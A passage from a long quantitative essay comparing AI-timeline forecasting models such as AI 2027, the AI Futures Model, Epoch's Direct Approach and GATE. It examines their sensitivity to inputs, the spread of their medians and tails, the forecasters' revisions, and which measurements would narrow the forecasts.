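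The two years attributed to less help from AI arose because the old model ignored diminishing returns to software research and overestimated how much AI would help on the way to the superhuman coder. Half of that overestimate came from a bug, and half from the formula the forecasters chose to fill in the years between the present and that milestone. The project says that improvements to the modeling changed its views more than new evidence did.

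The size of the revision also depends on which old date is used for comparison. The old model's date of January 2027 assumes superexponential growth. With exponential growth, it gives September 2028, and the new date is 3.25 years after that. Part of the delay had also already appeared in 2025, when corrections published after titotal's critique, including a fix for the bug in the breakdown, moved the old model's median to November 2029.

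Newspapers then made the change look larger or simpler than it was. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that several articles compared the forecasters' old most likely year, 2027, with the date the new model gives when every input is set to its median. Those two dates and a forecast's median are three different numbers. When a distribution has a long late tail, the most likely year is usually the earliest of the three. In April 2025, when the AI 2027 scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

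### Why a breakdown depends on the order of the changes

Modelers usually estimate how many years each change contributes by applying the changes one after another and recording how far the forecast date moves at each step. These shifts always add up to the total, but the size of each can depend on the order of the changes.

The AI 2027 time-horizon model makes this easy to see. The table gives rough waits for a superhuman coder with Lifland's median inputs.

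| | AI speeds up research | AI gives no help |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential growth | 21 months | 41 months |
| Exponential growth | 40 months | 77 months |

Removing both superexponential growth and AI's help from a model that starts with them lengthens the wait by 56 months. If the growth curve is changed first, that change adds 19 months, and removing AI's help then adds 37. If AI's help is removed first, that adds 20 months, and changing the growth curve then adds 36. Each change adds nearly twice as many months when it is made second, because AI's help and a faster growth curve both save more time when the wait is longer.

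Each change on its own adds about 20 months, so 17 of the 56 months come from combining them. A modeler can divide those 17 months between the changes by averaging each change's effect over every possible order, which economists call the Shapley value. In this example, each change then accounts for about 28 months. The AI Futures Project's breakdown has four changes, which can be ordered 24 ways, but the modeler would need only 16 runs, one for each combination of old and new versions.

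The interaction probably affects the one-year delay attributed to slower growth in compute and staff. When Lifland made the same kind of revision to the old model in May 2025, the median of its time-horizon version didn't move. A slowdown that starts in 2028 or 2029 has no effect if the superhuman coder arrives in January 2027, but it adds a year if other changes have already pushed the date into the 2030s. So if the project had applied this change first, it could have attributed about zero delay to it and the extra year to the other three changes.

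The effect of new data also depends on the model's structure. In the April 2026 revision, the shorter doubling time moved Kokotajlo's forecast about a year earlier. The shift would have been larger with exponential growth in time horizons, where each doubling takes as much progress as the last, and zero in a model that doesn't use time horizons.

### Medians that moved without a model

Many revisions don't come from a model at all. The AI Futures Project has published the history of its forecasters' medians for AGI, by which it means an AI at least as good as the top experts at virtually every cognitive task. Lifland's record includes a reason for most of the changes:

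| Date | Median | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Suspected that people who work on AI are biased toward early dates |
| July 2022 | 2050 | Had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Probably faster progress than expected, including GPT-4, and Cotra's update |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly spending time with people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results of the AI 2027 model and high scores on RE-Bench |
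| April 2025 | 2031 | Final results of the AI 2027 model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI was slowing some programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results of the AI Futures Model |

Lifland's median had already fallen by 25 years before the model gave any results, and each later change was at most three years. Lifland also adjusted the model's results in making the forecast. In December 2025 the model's median for an Automated Coder was late 2030, while Lifland's was mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. For AGI, Lifland's median was about 1.5 years earlier than the model's because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy.

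Kokotajlo's median fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020, then to 2030 in November 2020. Part of the last drop came from a change in the question, because the November figure was for a "point of no return" rather than AGI.

The question changed again in August 2026, when the AI Futures Project decided that all its forecasts would describe what happens if developers go as fast as is technically feasible. It had said that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but some of its forecasters had been assuming there would be none. The medians became only slightly earlier in that update, which also added the uplift and revenue methods.

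## Different inputs behind the median, the early tail and the late tail

Most of the revisions and tests so far concern the median, but a forecast made by simulation also has an early and a late tail. The 10th percentile is the date by which a tenth of the simulation runs have reached the milestone, and the 90th is the date by which nine tenths have. An input can move one of these dates by decades without changing another.

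### The worked example at three percentiles

In the first section's example, developers start from runs of 10^27 operations and effective compute grows by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year. Suppose the modeler puts the 10th percentile of the requirement at 10^30, the median at 10^33 and the 90th percentile at 10^36. If the other inputs are fixed, a higher requirement always means a later date, so these three values give the same percentiles of the wait.

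| Assumption | 10th percentile (10^30) | Median (10^33) | 90th percentile (10^36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All growth continues | 2.5 years | 5.0 years | 7.5 years |
| Spending growth stops after year 3 | 2.5 years | 6.4 years | 10.7 years |
| Spending reaches the same ceiling in half the time | 2.1 years | 6.4 years | 10.7 years |
| Algorithmic gains stop at 1,000-fold | 2.5 years | 5.0 years | 8.6 years |
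| Spending stops after year 3 and algorithms at 1,000-fold | 2.5 years | 7.5 years | 22.5 years |

If spending stops growing after year 3, it reaches a ceiling of about 32 times today's level. This doesn't delay 10^30, because developers reach it while spending is still growing, but it delays 10^33 by 1.4 years and 10^36 by 3.2 years. If developers reach the spending ceiling twice as fast, the 10th percentile comes about four months earlier, but the median and the late-tail date don't move.

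At the 90th percentile, the limit on algorithms adds 1.1 years on its own and the spending stop adds 3.2, but the two together add 15. Once both have taken effect, further growth comes only from cheaper hardware, and each order of magnitude takes five years.

The compute requirement may also be impossible to meet. If the modeler gives that a 10% chance and spreads the other 90% as before, and all growth continues, the 10th percentile moves about six weeks later, the median about three months later, and the 90th percentile no longer has a date.

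The early tail depends on the low end of the compute requirement and on growth over the next few years. The late tail depends on ceilings, limits to algorithmic progress and the chance that the requirement is out of reach.

Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, described the resulting distribution in 2025 as "this decade or bust". Training compute had been growing more than fourfold a year, and he thought that pace could not continue past 2030. Progress would then have to come mostly from algorithms, where the easy gains would also run out, so the yearly probability of AGI would fall sharply. Patel has since moved his forecast earlier, but his argument is about how the probability is spread around the median, whatever the median is.

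### How past training runs shape the Direct Approach's early tail

Epoch AI's Direct Approach forecast has a 10th percentile of 2025, a median of 2029 and a 90th percentile of 2084. The 10th percentile is four years before the median, and the 90th is 55 years after it. The distribution for the compute requirement is roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale before Epoch adjusts it for past training runs, so most of the asymmetry in the forecast comes from other parts of the model.

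One source is the update for training runs that did not produce transformative AI. Epoch treats the arrival of transformative AI as a random event whose yearly rate depends on the size of the runs developers are doing. If the requirement is T and the runs use C operations, the rate is

(C / T)^0.3

When the runs are as large as the requirement, the rate is one arrival a year, so there is a 37% chance that a year passes without one. When they are 100 times smaller, the rate is 0.25 a year. The exponent of 0.3 sets how gradually the rate falls as runs get smaller, and Epoch chose it only to smooth the update.

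Epoch then applies the formula to a simplified history of eight years with runs of 10^17 operations, two years at 10^23 and one year at 10^25, with no transformative AI in any of them. The probability of this history is 0.2% if the requirement is 10^23, 22% if it is 10^25, 68% if it is 10^27 and 99% if it is 10^32. Epoch multiplies its original probability for each requirement by the probability of the history under that requirement, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

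The next table applies this rule to a bell-shaped distribution with a median of 10^32 operations and a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, which is close to Epoch's after its upper-bound adjustment. The figures are rough calculations, not Epoch's results. The last column adds one more year without transformative AI, with training compute at Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 operations. If algorithms improve threefold a year for two years, that is equivalent to 4.5 × 10^27 operations with 2023 algorithms.

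| Percentile of the requirement | Before the update | After Epoch's update | After a further year at Grok 4's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 10^25.6 | 10^28.1 | 10^29.5 |
| 50th | 10^32.0 | 10^32.9 | 10^33.7 |
| 90th | 10^38.4 | 10^38.9 | 10^39.3 |

Epoch's update raises the 10th percentile by 2.5 orders of magnitude and the 90th by only 0.5. The early tail therefore depends heavily on the rule for learning from past runs, which has little to do with the two guesses behind the requirement. The rule also conflicts slightly with the rest of the model. In the simulation, transformative AI arrives as soon as effective compute passes the requirement, so a run of 10^25 operations without transformative AI should rule out every requirement below 10^25 and leave the relative probabilities of the higher ones unchanged. Updating this way would put the 10th percentile at about 10^27.3.

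Convergence Analysis could not push the median earlier than 2025 because of this update. Epoch let users switch the update off, but Convergence Analysis didn't examine the model without it. Its 2024 run and Epoch's current results both have a 10th percentile of 2025, although their medians are four years apart. The late tails differ, with the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at 79% in the 2024 run, which put the 90th percentile after 2100, and 91% in Epoch's current results.

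### What the arrival of 2026 does to the forecast

The Direct Approach's 10th-percentile date has now passed without an economic change on the scale of the industrial revolution. An event with a 10% chance fails to happen nine times out of ten, so this alone doesn't count against the forecast. The lack of such a change is also an imperfect test, because Epoch's milestone is a system that would cause the change if people deployed it widely, and such a system could exist for some time before its effects appeared.

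If transformative AI does not exist by the end of 2026, the forecast has to drop the runs in which it had already arrived. Assuming the probability between 2025 and 2029 is spread evenly, about 20% of the total probability falls before 2027. The median then moves to the old 60th percentile, shortly after 2030. The chance of transformative AI by 2030 drops from 57% to about 46%, and the 90th percentile moves from 2084 to after 2100.

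Updating on the size of the runs uses more of the evidence than updating on the date. Runs of 10^25 operations, the largest in Epoch's history, are no longer rare. The EU's AI Act uses that size to identify models that pose systemic risks, and Epoch AI tracks the models above it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028. In the table above, the further year at Grok 4's size raises the 10th percentile of the requirement by about 1.5 orders of magnitude and the median by 0.8. Under the model's central growth rates, these increases correspond to delays of about a year and a half and just under a year.

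### The Direct Approach's late tail

The late tail is long because effective compute grows much more slowly in the model's later years. With Epoch's central values, it grows by about 0.9 orders of magnitude a year at first, so each order of magnitude takes 13 months. Spending reaches its ceiling around 2030, algorithms reach their limit in the early 2040s, and the gains from specialized chips run out in the late 2040s. After that, general hardware progress and a growing world economy add about 0.08 orders of magnitude a year, so each order of magnitude takes about 12 years.

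On this central path, developers would meet the 90th-percentile requirement of 10^38.9 in the mid-2050s. The published date is 2084, so about three decades of the late tail come from runs with lower limits or slower growth than the central values. Better evidence on the requirement alone would not remove those decades.

The other models' ranges for compute requirements are also too symmetric to explain such a long late tail. *GATE*'s range, for example, extends 3.5 orders of magnitude below its central value and 4.5 above.

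A small change can also push the 90th percentile past 2100. Epoch's model puts only about one percentage point of probability between 2084 and 2100, so moving slightly more than one run in a hundred past 2100 would be enough. Cotra's forecast has no 90th percentile this century because it gives a 78% chance by 2100.

### Growth curves in the AI 2027 model

In the AI 2027 time-horizon model, the shape of the growth curve largely determines where a run falls in the distribution. The superexponential runs, which make up 45% of Lifland's runs, give the earliest dates and determine the forecast from roughly the 5th percentile to the 50th. The forecast's 10th percentile is about the 22nd percentile of the superexponential runs. Its 90th percentile falls near the boundary between the exponential runs and the 10% of runs in which growth slows, though the groups overlap somewhat.

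The next table shows how much two inputs matter in each group, using Lifland's ranges and leaving out the speed-up from AI-assisted research.

| Input | Range | Swing in superexponential runs | Swing in exponential runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current doubling time | 2.5 to 9 months | 53 months | 106 months |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 1 month to 1,200 years | 13 months | 62 months |

The doubling time matters four times as much as the required horizon in the early part of the distribution, but less than twice as much in the later part. Forecasters who disagree about the horizon therefore disagree mostly about the late dates.

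The probability of superexponential growth matters most near the median. Raising it to 55% moves the median into the superexponential group, but moves the overall 10th percentile only from the 22nd to the 18th percentile of that group.

### Tails that forecasters set by judgment

The AI Futures Project's forecasters adjust their model's output by hand, and they change the late tail most. In December 2025, Lifland moved the median date for the Automated Coder about a year and a half later, but he moved the 90th percentile 23 years later, from 2062 to 2085. The AI Futures Project's reasons include undiscovered mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the distribution on both sides, leaving a 6% chance that AGI still won't exist in 2050.

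Brendan Halstead made a similar change in the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, which roughly doubles the chance of a date after January 2035. Varying the model's inputs cannot account for this added probability, because it represents factors the model leaves out.

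In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that another year of data should, on average, narrow the forecast. If progress looks as fast as expected or faster, the forecasters will probably become slightly more confident. If it looks slower, they may become less confident, because the remaining probability spreads over later years, when computation and research staff grow more slowly.

### Correlated inputs

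In the AI Futures Model, 17% of all runs accelerate at least as strongly as the AI 2027 model did, compared with 35% of the runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. Runs that accelerate this strongly are therefore about 2.6 times as likely as other runs to reach a superhuman coder in 2027. This acceleration can't itself make the superhuman coder arrive early, because it happens after AI has taken over all the research and the calculation includes only gains in research taste.

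The two go together partly because some inputs strengthen automation both before and after the superhuman coder, and partly because the modelers assumed that the inputs governing how fast coding ability improves are correlated with those governing research taste. Rerunning the model without the assumed correlations would show how much of the difference they cause.

Monte Carlo filtering means selecting the runs with a given outcome and examining their inputs. It shows which combinations of inputs produce the early tail. A test that changes one input at a time holds the others at their medians, so it misses those combinations.

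In the worked example, the growth rates of spending and algorithms each have a mean of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the requirement is fixed at 10^33. Moving either rate alone from its 10th to its 90th percentile changes the wait by 1.1 years regardless of how the two rates are correlated, so this test does not capture the effect of that correlation.

| Relation between spending and algorithms | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
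|---|---|---|---|
| They rise and fall together | 4.1 years | 5.0 years | 6.4 years |
| They are independent | 4.3 years | 5.0 years | 5.9 years |
| One rises exactly as the other falls | 5.0 years | 5.0 years | 5.0 years |

The two rates would rise and fall together if spending paid for the experiments that improve algorithms, and would move in opposite directions if companies short of compute worked harder on efficiency. The median and the result of the one-at-a-time test are the same in all three cases, but the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles ranges from zero to 2.2 years.

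The standard method of splitting variance with Sobol indices assumes independent inputs, so it doesn't solve the problem. When inputs are correlated, they account for part of the variance jointly, and the modeler has to decide how to divide it.

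## What divides the modelers, and which measurements would settle it

The table compares six of the models by milestone and by the inputs that move the date most and least. Most of the shifts in the date come from the rough calculations in earlier sections, but those for Davidson's model, for the compute requirement in GATE and for the growth factor in the AI Futures Model come from published runs.

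| Model | Milestone | Largest swing | Smallest swing | Systematic sensitivity study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Transformative AI | Choice of anchor (44 years) | Faster spending growth (none) | No, only conservative and aggressive versions |
| Direct Approach | Transformative AI | K-performance (16 years) | Spending growth (1 year) | No, but outsiders tested some inputs |
| Davidson | Full automation | Compute requirement (12 years) | Spending growth (2 years) | For the takeoff's length, one input at a time |
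| GATE | Full automation, including physical work | Compute requirement (decades) | Starting software efficiency (none) | No, though Epoch plans one |
| AI 2027 | Superhuman coder | Current doubling time (4 to 9 years) | Starting horizon (under a year in superexponential runs) | No, but critics tested parts of the code |
| AI Futures Model | Automated Coder | Growth factor of the doublings (21 years) | Research taste (very little) | A basic one by the developers |

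In most rows, the largest swing comes from an input that sets how far away the milestone is, and nobody has measured that distance directly. The small swings hold only within the ranges tested. Spending growth appears to have little effect in the biological anchors model, but the superforecasters' much lower figures moved the model's forecast date by about 40 years. Sarma and colleagues note that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested either that model or Davidson's.

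### Numbers or structure

Two forecasters disagree about input values if one can get the other's date by changing the inputs of a model they share, and about model structure if no values they would accept produce that date.

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead all use the AI Futures Model, so many of their differences are numerical. In April, two time-horizon inputs explained almost all of the gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for the Automated Coder. On takeoff, they differ mainly about research taste. The next table gives the values Lifland and colleagues reported in August. Its last column is a rough calculation using the taste formula from the section on the AI Futures Model, with only AI's taste improving.

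| Forecaster | Rate at which AI's taste improves | Advantage of a top researcher over a median one | Time for each doubling of research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2.3 | 4 | 7% longer than the last |
| Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo | 3.0 | 4 | 11% shorter |

New evidence in November brought the three modelers' forecasts much closer together. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. All three now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that makes human researchers obsolete, in 2027.

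Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three, the forecasters' shared model had given less than a 4% chance of the 1.7-fold speed-up by November. The forecasters kept only the runs that matched the speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. If the model's equations are sound, the remaining runs show which inputs were wrong. Otherwise, those runs may match the speed-up for the wrong reasons, and their dates are unreliable. The group considered changes to both inputs and equations but reached no strong conclusion.

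Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, disagrees with Kokotajlo about what happens once AI does the research. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil attributes most of their disagreement to how likely they think a software-only singularity is, meaning a software intelligence explosion that continues through many orders of magnitude. Erdil considers it 10% to 20% likely within three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and expects AI's remaining weaknesses, such as its need for large amounts of data, to disappear soon afterward.

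The modelers disagree about both the value of r, the returns to software research, and whether it would stay constant while AI made software thousands of times more efficient. The estimates of r that GATE and other models rely on, which Erdil helped produce, fall on both sides of 1. They describe past progress, made mostly by people over a limited range of efficiency. Whether r would stay constant is a question about the form of the equation, and no estimate of its past value can answer it.

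Sharing a model doesn't guarantee similar dates either. Erdil and Matthew Barnett both helped create GATE, but in an earlier conversation that Epoch AI published, they gave different median dates for American economic growth above 5% a year. Barnett's was 2035 to 2040, and Erdil's was about 20 years later because he thought AI was improving slowly at common sense and routine physical tasks. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE's median inputs give AGI in 2034, well before Erdil's date for full automation. Erdil's forecast has since changed a lot. An earlier episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast with him and Tamay Besiroglu opens under the heading "AGI will take another 3 decades".

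In comments for Epoch AI, Ryan Greenblatt tentatively concluded that no change to GATE's parameters could make up for its modeling choices. Benzell and Fradkin had the opposite complaint, that no permitted inputs gave them a future without a surge in growth. Better measurements of GATE's inputs would not resolve either objection.

Much of the disagreement about takeoff is also about which processes to model, and deciding that probably matters more at this stage than better evidence on the inputs. Kokotajlo trusts the AI Futures Model less for takeoff than for timelines, because takeoff is poorly understood and few people have studied it. In December 2025 Lifland put the chance of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years at 60%, up from the model's 43%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on making chips. In August Halstead capped takeoff at two,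 five or ten years in some runs for the same reason.

### What a measurement is worth

When modelers disagree about numbers, a measurement is useful to the extent that it narrows the spread in forecast dates. Each input's contribution to that spread is its range multiplied by how much the date shifts per unit change in the input.

The three-input uplift model is a good example because its sensitivities are simple. Doubling the estimate of today's gain (the uplift minus 1) brings the forecast forward by one doubling time. The table starts from Kokotajlo's August medians of 2 for current uplift, 20 for the target and 5 months for the doubling time. The ranges come from the evidence available then.

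| Input | Range | Sensitivity | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current uplift | 1.2 to 4, or 3.9 doublings of the gain | 5 months per doubling | 20 months |
| Doubling time | 3.5 to 6 months | 4.2 months per month | 11 months |
| Target uplift | 20 to 32, or 0.7 doublings | 5 months per doubling | 4 months |

If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total spread is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 22 months. Measuring the current uplift perfectly would reduce the spread by 11 months, to 11, rather than by the full 20. Measuring the doubling time perfectly would reduce it by only about 3 months, and settling the target by less than one.

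A rough measurement of the current uplift, the largest input, would reduce the total spread almost as much as a perfect one. If a study narrowed the uplift to a twofold range, the total spread would fall to about 12 months. A rough measurement of uplift would therefore be more useful than a precise measurement of either of the other inputs.

### Measurements that would move the median

Existing estimates of coding uplift conflict. METR's randomized trial in 2025 found that experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. METR thinks the uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 from its later study is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026 and now informally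 report about 12.

Exaggerated self-reports matter less when the reported uplift is large. The programmers in the 2025 trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4. Correcting the April survey by the same factor would lower the uplift from 4 to 2.8 and make the forecast date of the Automated Coder less than four months later, at five months per doubling. The same correction would turn a reported uplift of 1.25 into a slowdown.

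The METR assessment behind the November forecasts considered both how fast the company's models were improving and what its staff reported. Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers examined internal performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed and attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica 2026) reports that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

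Cotra estimates the uplift to researchers' labor from the speed of AI progress. Progress comes from both compute and algorithms. Compute did not speed up, so for total progress to double, algorithms must have improved perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. Algorithmic progress depends on experiments as well as labor. If the two matter equally, labor uplift is roughly the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or about 4 to 9. Cotra raises this to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner.

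The next table applies the first two steps to METR's whole range. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR would not be surprised by any value from 1.3 to 3. The table assumes that AI caused 80% of the acceleration and that algorithms had supplied half of past progress. It also treats research uplift as equal to coding uplift, though coding uplift is probably higher. The calculations are rough and use the same target and doubling time as before.

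| | Low uplift | Central uplift | High uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| August evidence | 1.2 (May 2029) | 2 (May 2028) | 4 (September 2027) |
| November evidence | 2.2 (July 2028) | 7 (July 2027) | 18 (December 2026) |

The assessment moved the central date forward by about ten months, but the dates still span about 19 months, nearly as much as before. Squaring the speed-up turns moderate uncertainty about progress into large uncertainty about uplift.

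Anthropic may already have a narrower estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it would not necessarily settle the number. A more direct test would randomly assign a company's own engineers to work with or without its latest tools. Such a test would face a problem METR has already encountered, which is that the people who benefit most from AI are the least willing to work without it.

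The share of tasks AI can automate at each level of effective compute could account for an even larger spread in forecasts. In the simpler model by METR's Thomas Kwa, raising the automated share from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, a range of 1.2 orders of magnitude. On the usual S-shaped curve, going from 50% to 99% takes 4.6 such steps, which widens the range to about 5.4 orders of magnitude. At Epoch's measured growth of 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, that is a spread of about five years, before counting AI's help with research.

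Lifland and colleagues report the first data of this kind, a graph Anthropic published of the percentage of its research tasks at various levels of automation over time. Extrapolating the graph gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in late 2027. But the graph covers one company's tasks and plots them against time, so it can't show how automation would respond if compute growth slowed. Researchers could measure that response by giving a fixed list of tasks to several generations of models whose effective compute is known. For Davidson's model, the list would also have to include ordinary work outside AI companies.

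Research judgment barely moves the median for the Automated Coder, which needs no particular judgment, but it matters more for the Superhuman AI Researcher, which has to match the best human researchers. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 does about as well as "expert humans" on tasks with checkable answers. Halstead also took this as a sign that human-level coding was nearer. In the runs that match METR's speed-up, AI typically already had the judgment of a median researcher in September 2026.

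Measuring the rate of improvement that divides the three forecasters would require giving the same test to successive models, ideally with some questions whose answers become clear only after months of research. The rate matters less to the early takeoff than the sign of the acceleration suggests. By the formula behind the table of forecasters, the first five doublings of research speed take 5.7 times as long as the first doubling with Lifland's values and 4.0 times as long with Kokotajlo's. The gap becomes large only if the process continues for many doublings.

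### Measurements that would mostly narrow the tails

Measuring longer time horizons would help show whether their growth is superexponential. Most forecasters who use the horizon already assume it is, so confirmation would mainly rule out late dates. Finding exponential growth would be a bigger surprise, and assuming it moved Kokotajlo's median by five years in December. The uplift method, which the forecasters now weight most heavily, depends much less on the answer.

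The evidence to distinguish superexponential from exponential growth would probably arrive too late. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon spans 3.6 doublings, so its standard error is almost one doubling. If doublings take four months now, effective compute grows steadily, and each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before, the horizon will double eight times in 27 months, compared with 6.7 times under exponential growth. That difference is only about one and a half standard errors, and it wouldn't appear until early 2029.

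Measuring long horizons precisely takes a lot of expert time because skilled people have to do the tasks first. Timing three people on each of 50 one-hour tasks takes 150 hours. Doing the same with one-month tasks takes more than 12 years of expert work, and once AI could do those tasks, harder ones would be needed. Better measurements also wouldn't settle how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs, the input on which Kokotajlo and Lifland differed by a factor of 125.

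An experiment that varied compute and staff separately would help estimate the substitution parameter, ρ, which economists have so far estimated only from companies' past spending. The size of the change in compute or staff is crucial. The table uses the research equation from the section on returns to software research to show how much of its research speed a team would keep if it lost compute but not staff.

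| ρ | Half the compute | A tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 76% | 51% |
| 0 | 73% | 35% |
| −0.15 | 73% | 32% |
| −1 | 69% | 20% |

Researchers would learn almost nothing from halving the compute, because the differences are smaller than the normal variation between teams. A tenfold cut would separate the extremes, but not 0 from −0.15. A company could run such a test by giving similar teams very different amounts of compute for several months, but a leading developer has little reason to slow some of its teams down.

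METR's assessment offers indirect evidence on the same question. At ρ = −1, extra labor alone can speed up research at most 2.2-fold. METR's central estimate, that AI speeds up overall progress 1.8-fold, requires algorithms to improve about 2.6 times as fast. This counts against strong complementarity between labor and compute if experiment compute stayed on its earlier trend. Tadepalli's finding that Anthropic bought extra compute as its researchers became more productive weakens the inference, and the low end of METR's range is compatible with ρ = −1.

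ρ matters mainly once research labor has grown enormously or compute has stopped growing. Measuring it would therefore narrow forecasts of takeoff and of late arrival, but would have little effect on a median arrival date of 2027 or 2028.

The late tail also depends on whether current methods can reach the milestone at all. Sarma and colleagues expect the best evidence to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. They would look for gains on unfamiliar tasks, causal reasoning and long problems, because both sides already expect benchmark scores to keep rising. A plateau in these areas would lengthen the late tail, while steady gains would remove some of the simulations in which the milestone never arrives.

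### The slowdown factor

The experiment Barnett and Besiroglu proposed for measuring the human slowdown factor would cost much less than timing people on month-long tasks. Judges would read text from a model whose reducible loss is known, and researchers would compare the number of tokens the judges needed to distinguish it from human text with the number an ideal judge would need.

Measuring the slowdown factor exactly would reduce the spread of the Direct Approach's compute requirement by only about a quarter, although the factor moves the date by about 14 years. The length of the passage, K-performance, is just as uncertain, and it is a judgment about which texts would show competence. The measurement would hardly change the early tail, which depends mostly on the update for past training runs.

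The AI Futures Project's forecasts don't use the slowdown factor, so the experiment would move neither their medians nor their tails.
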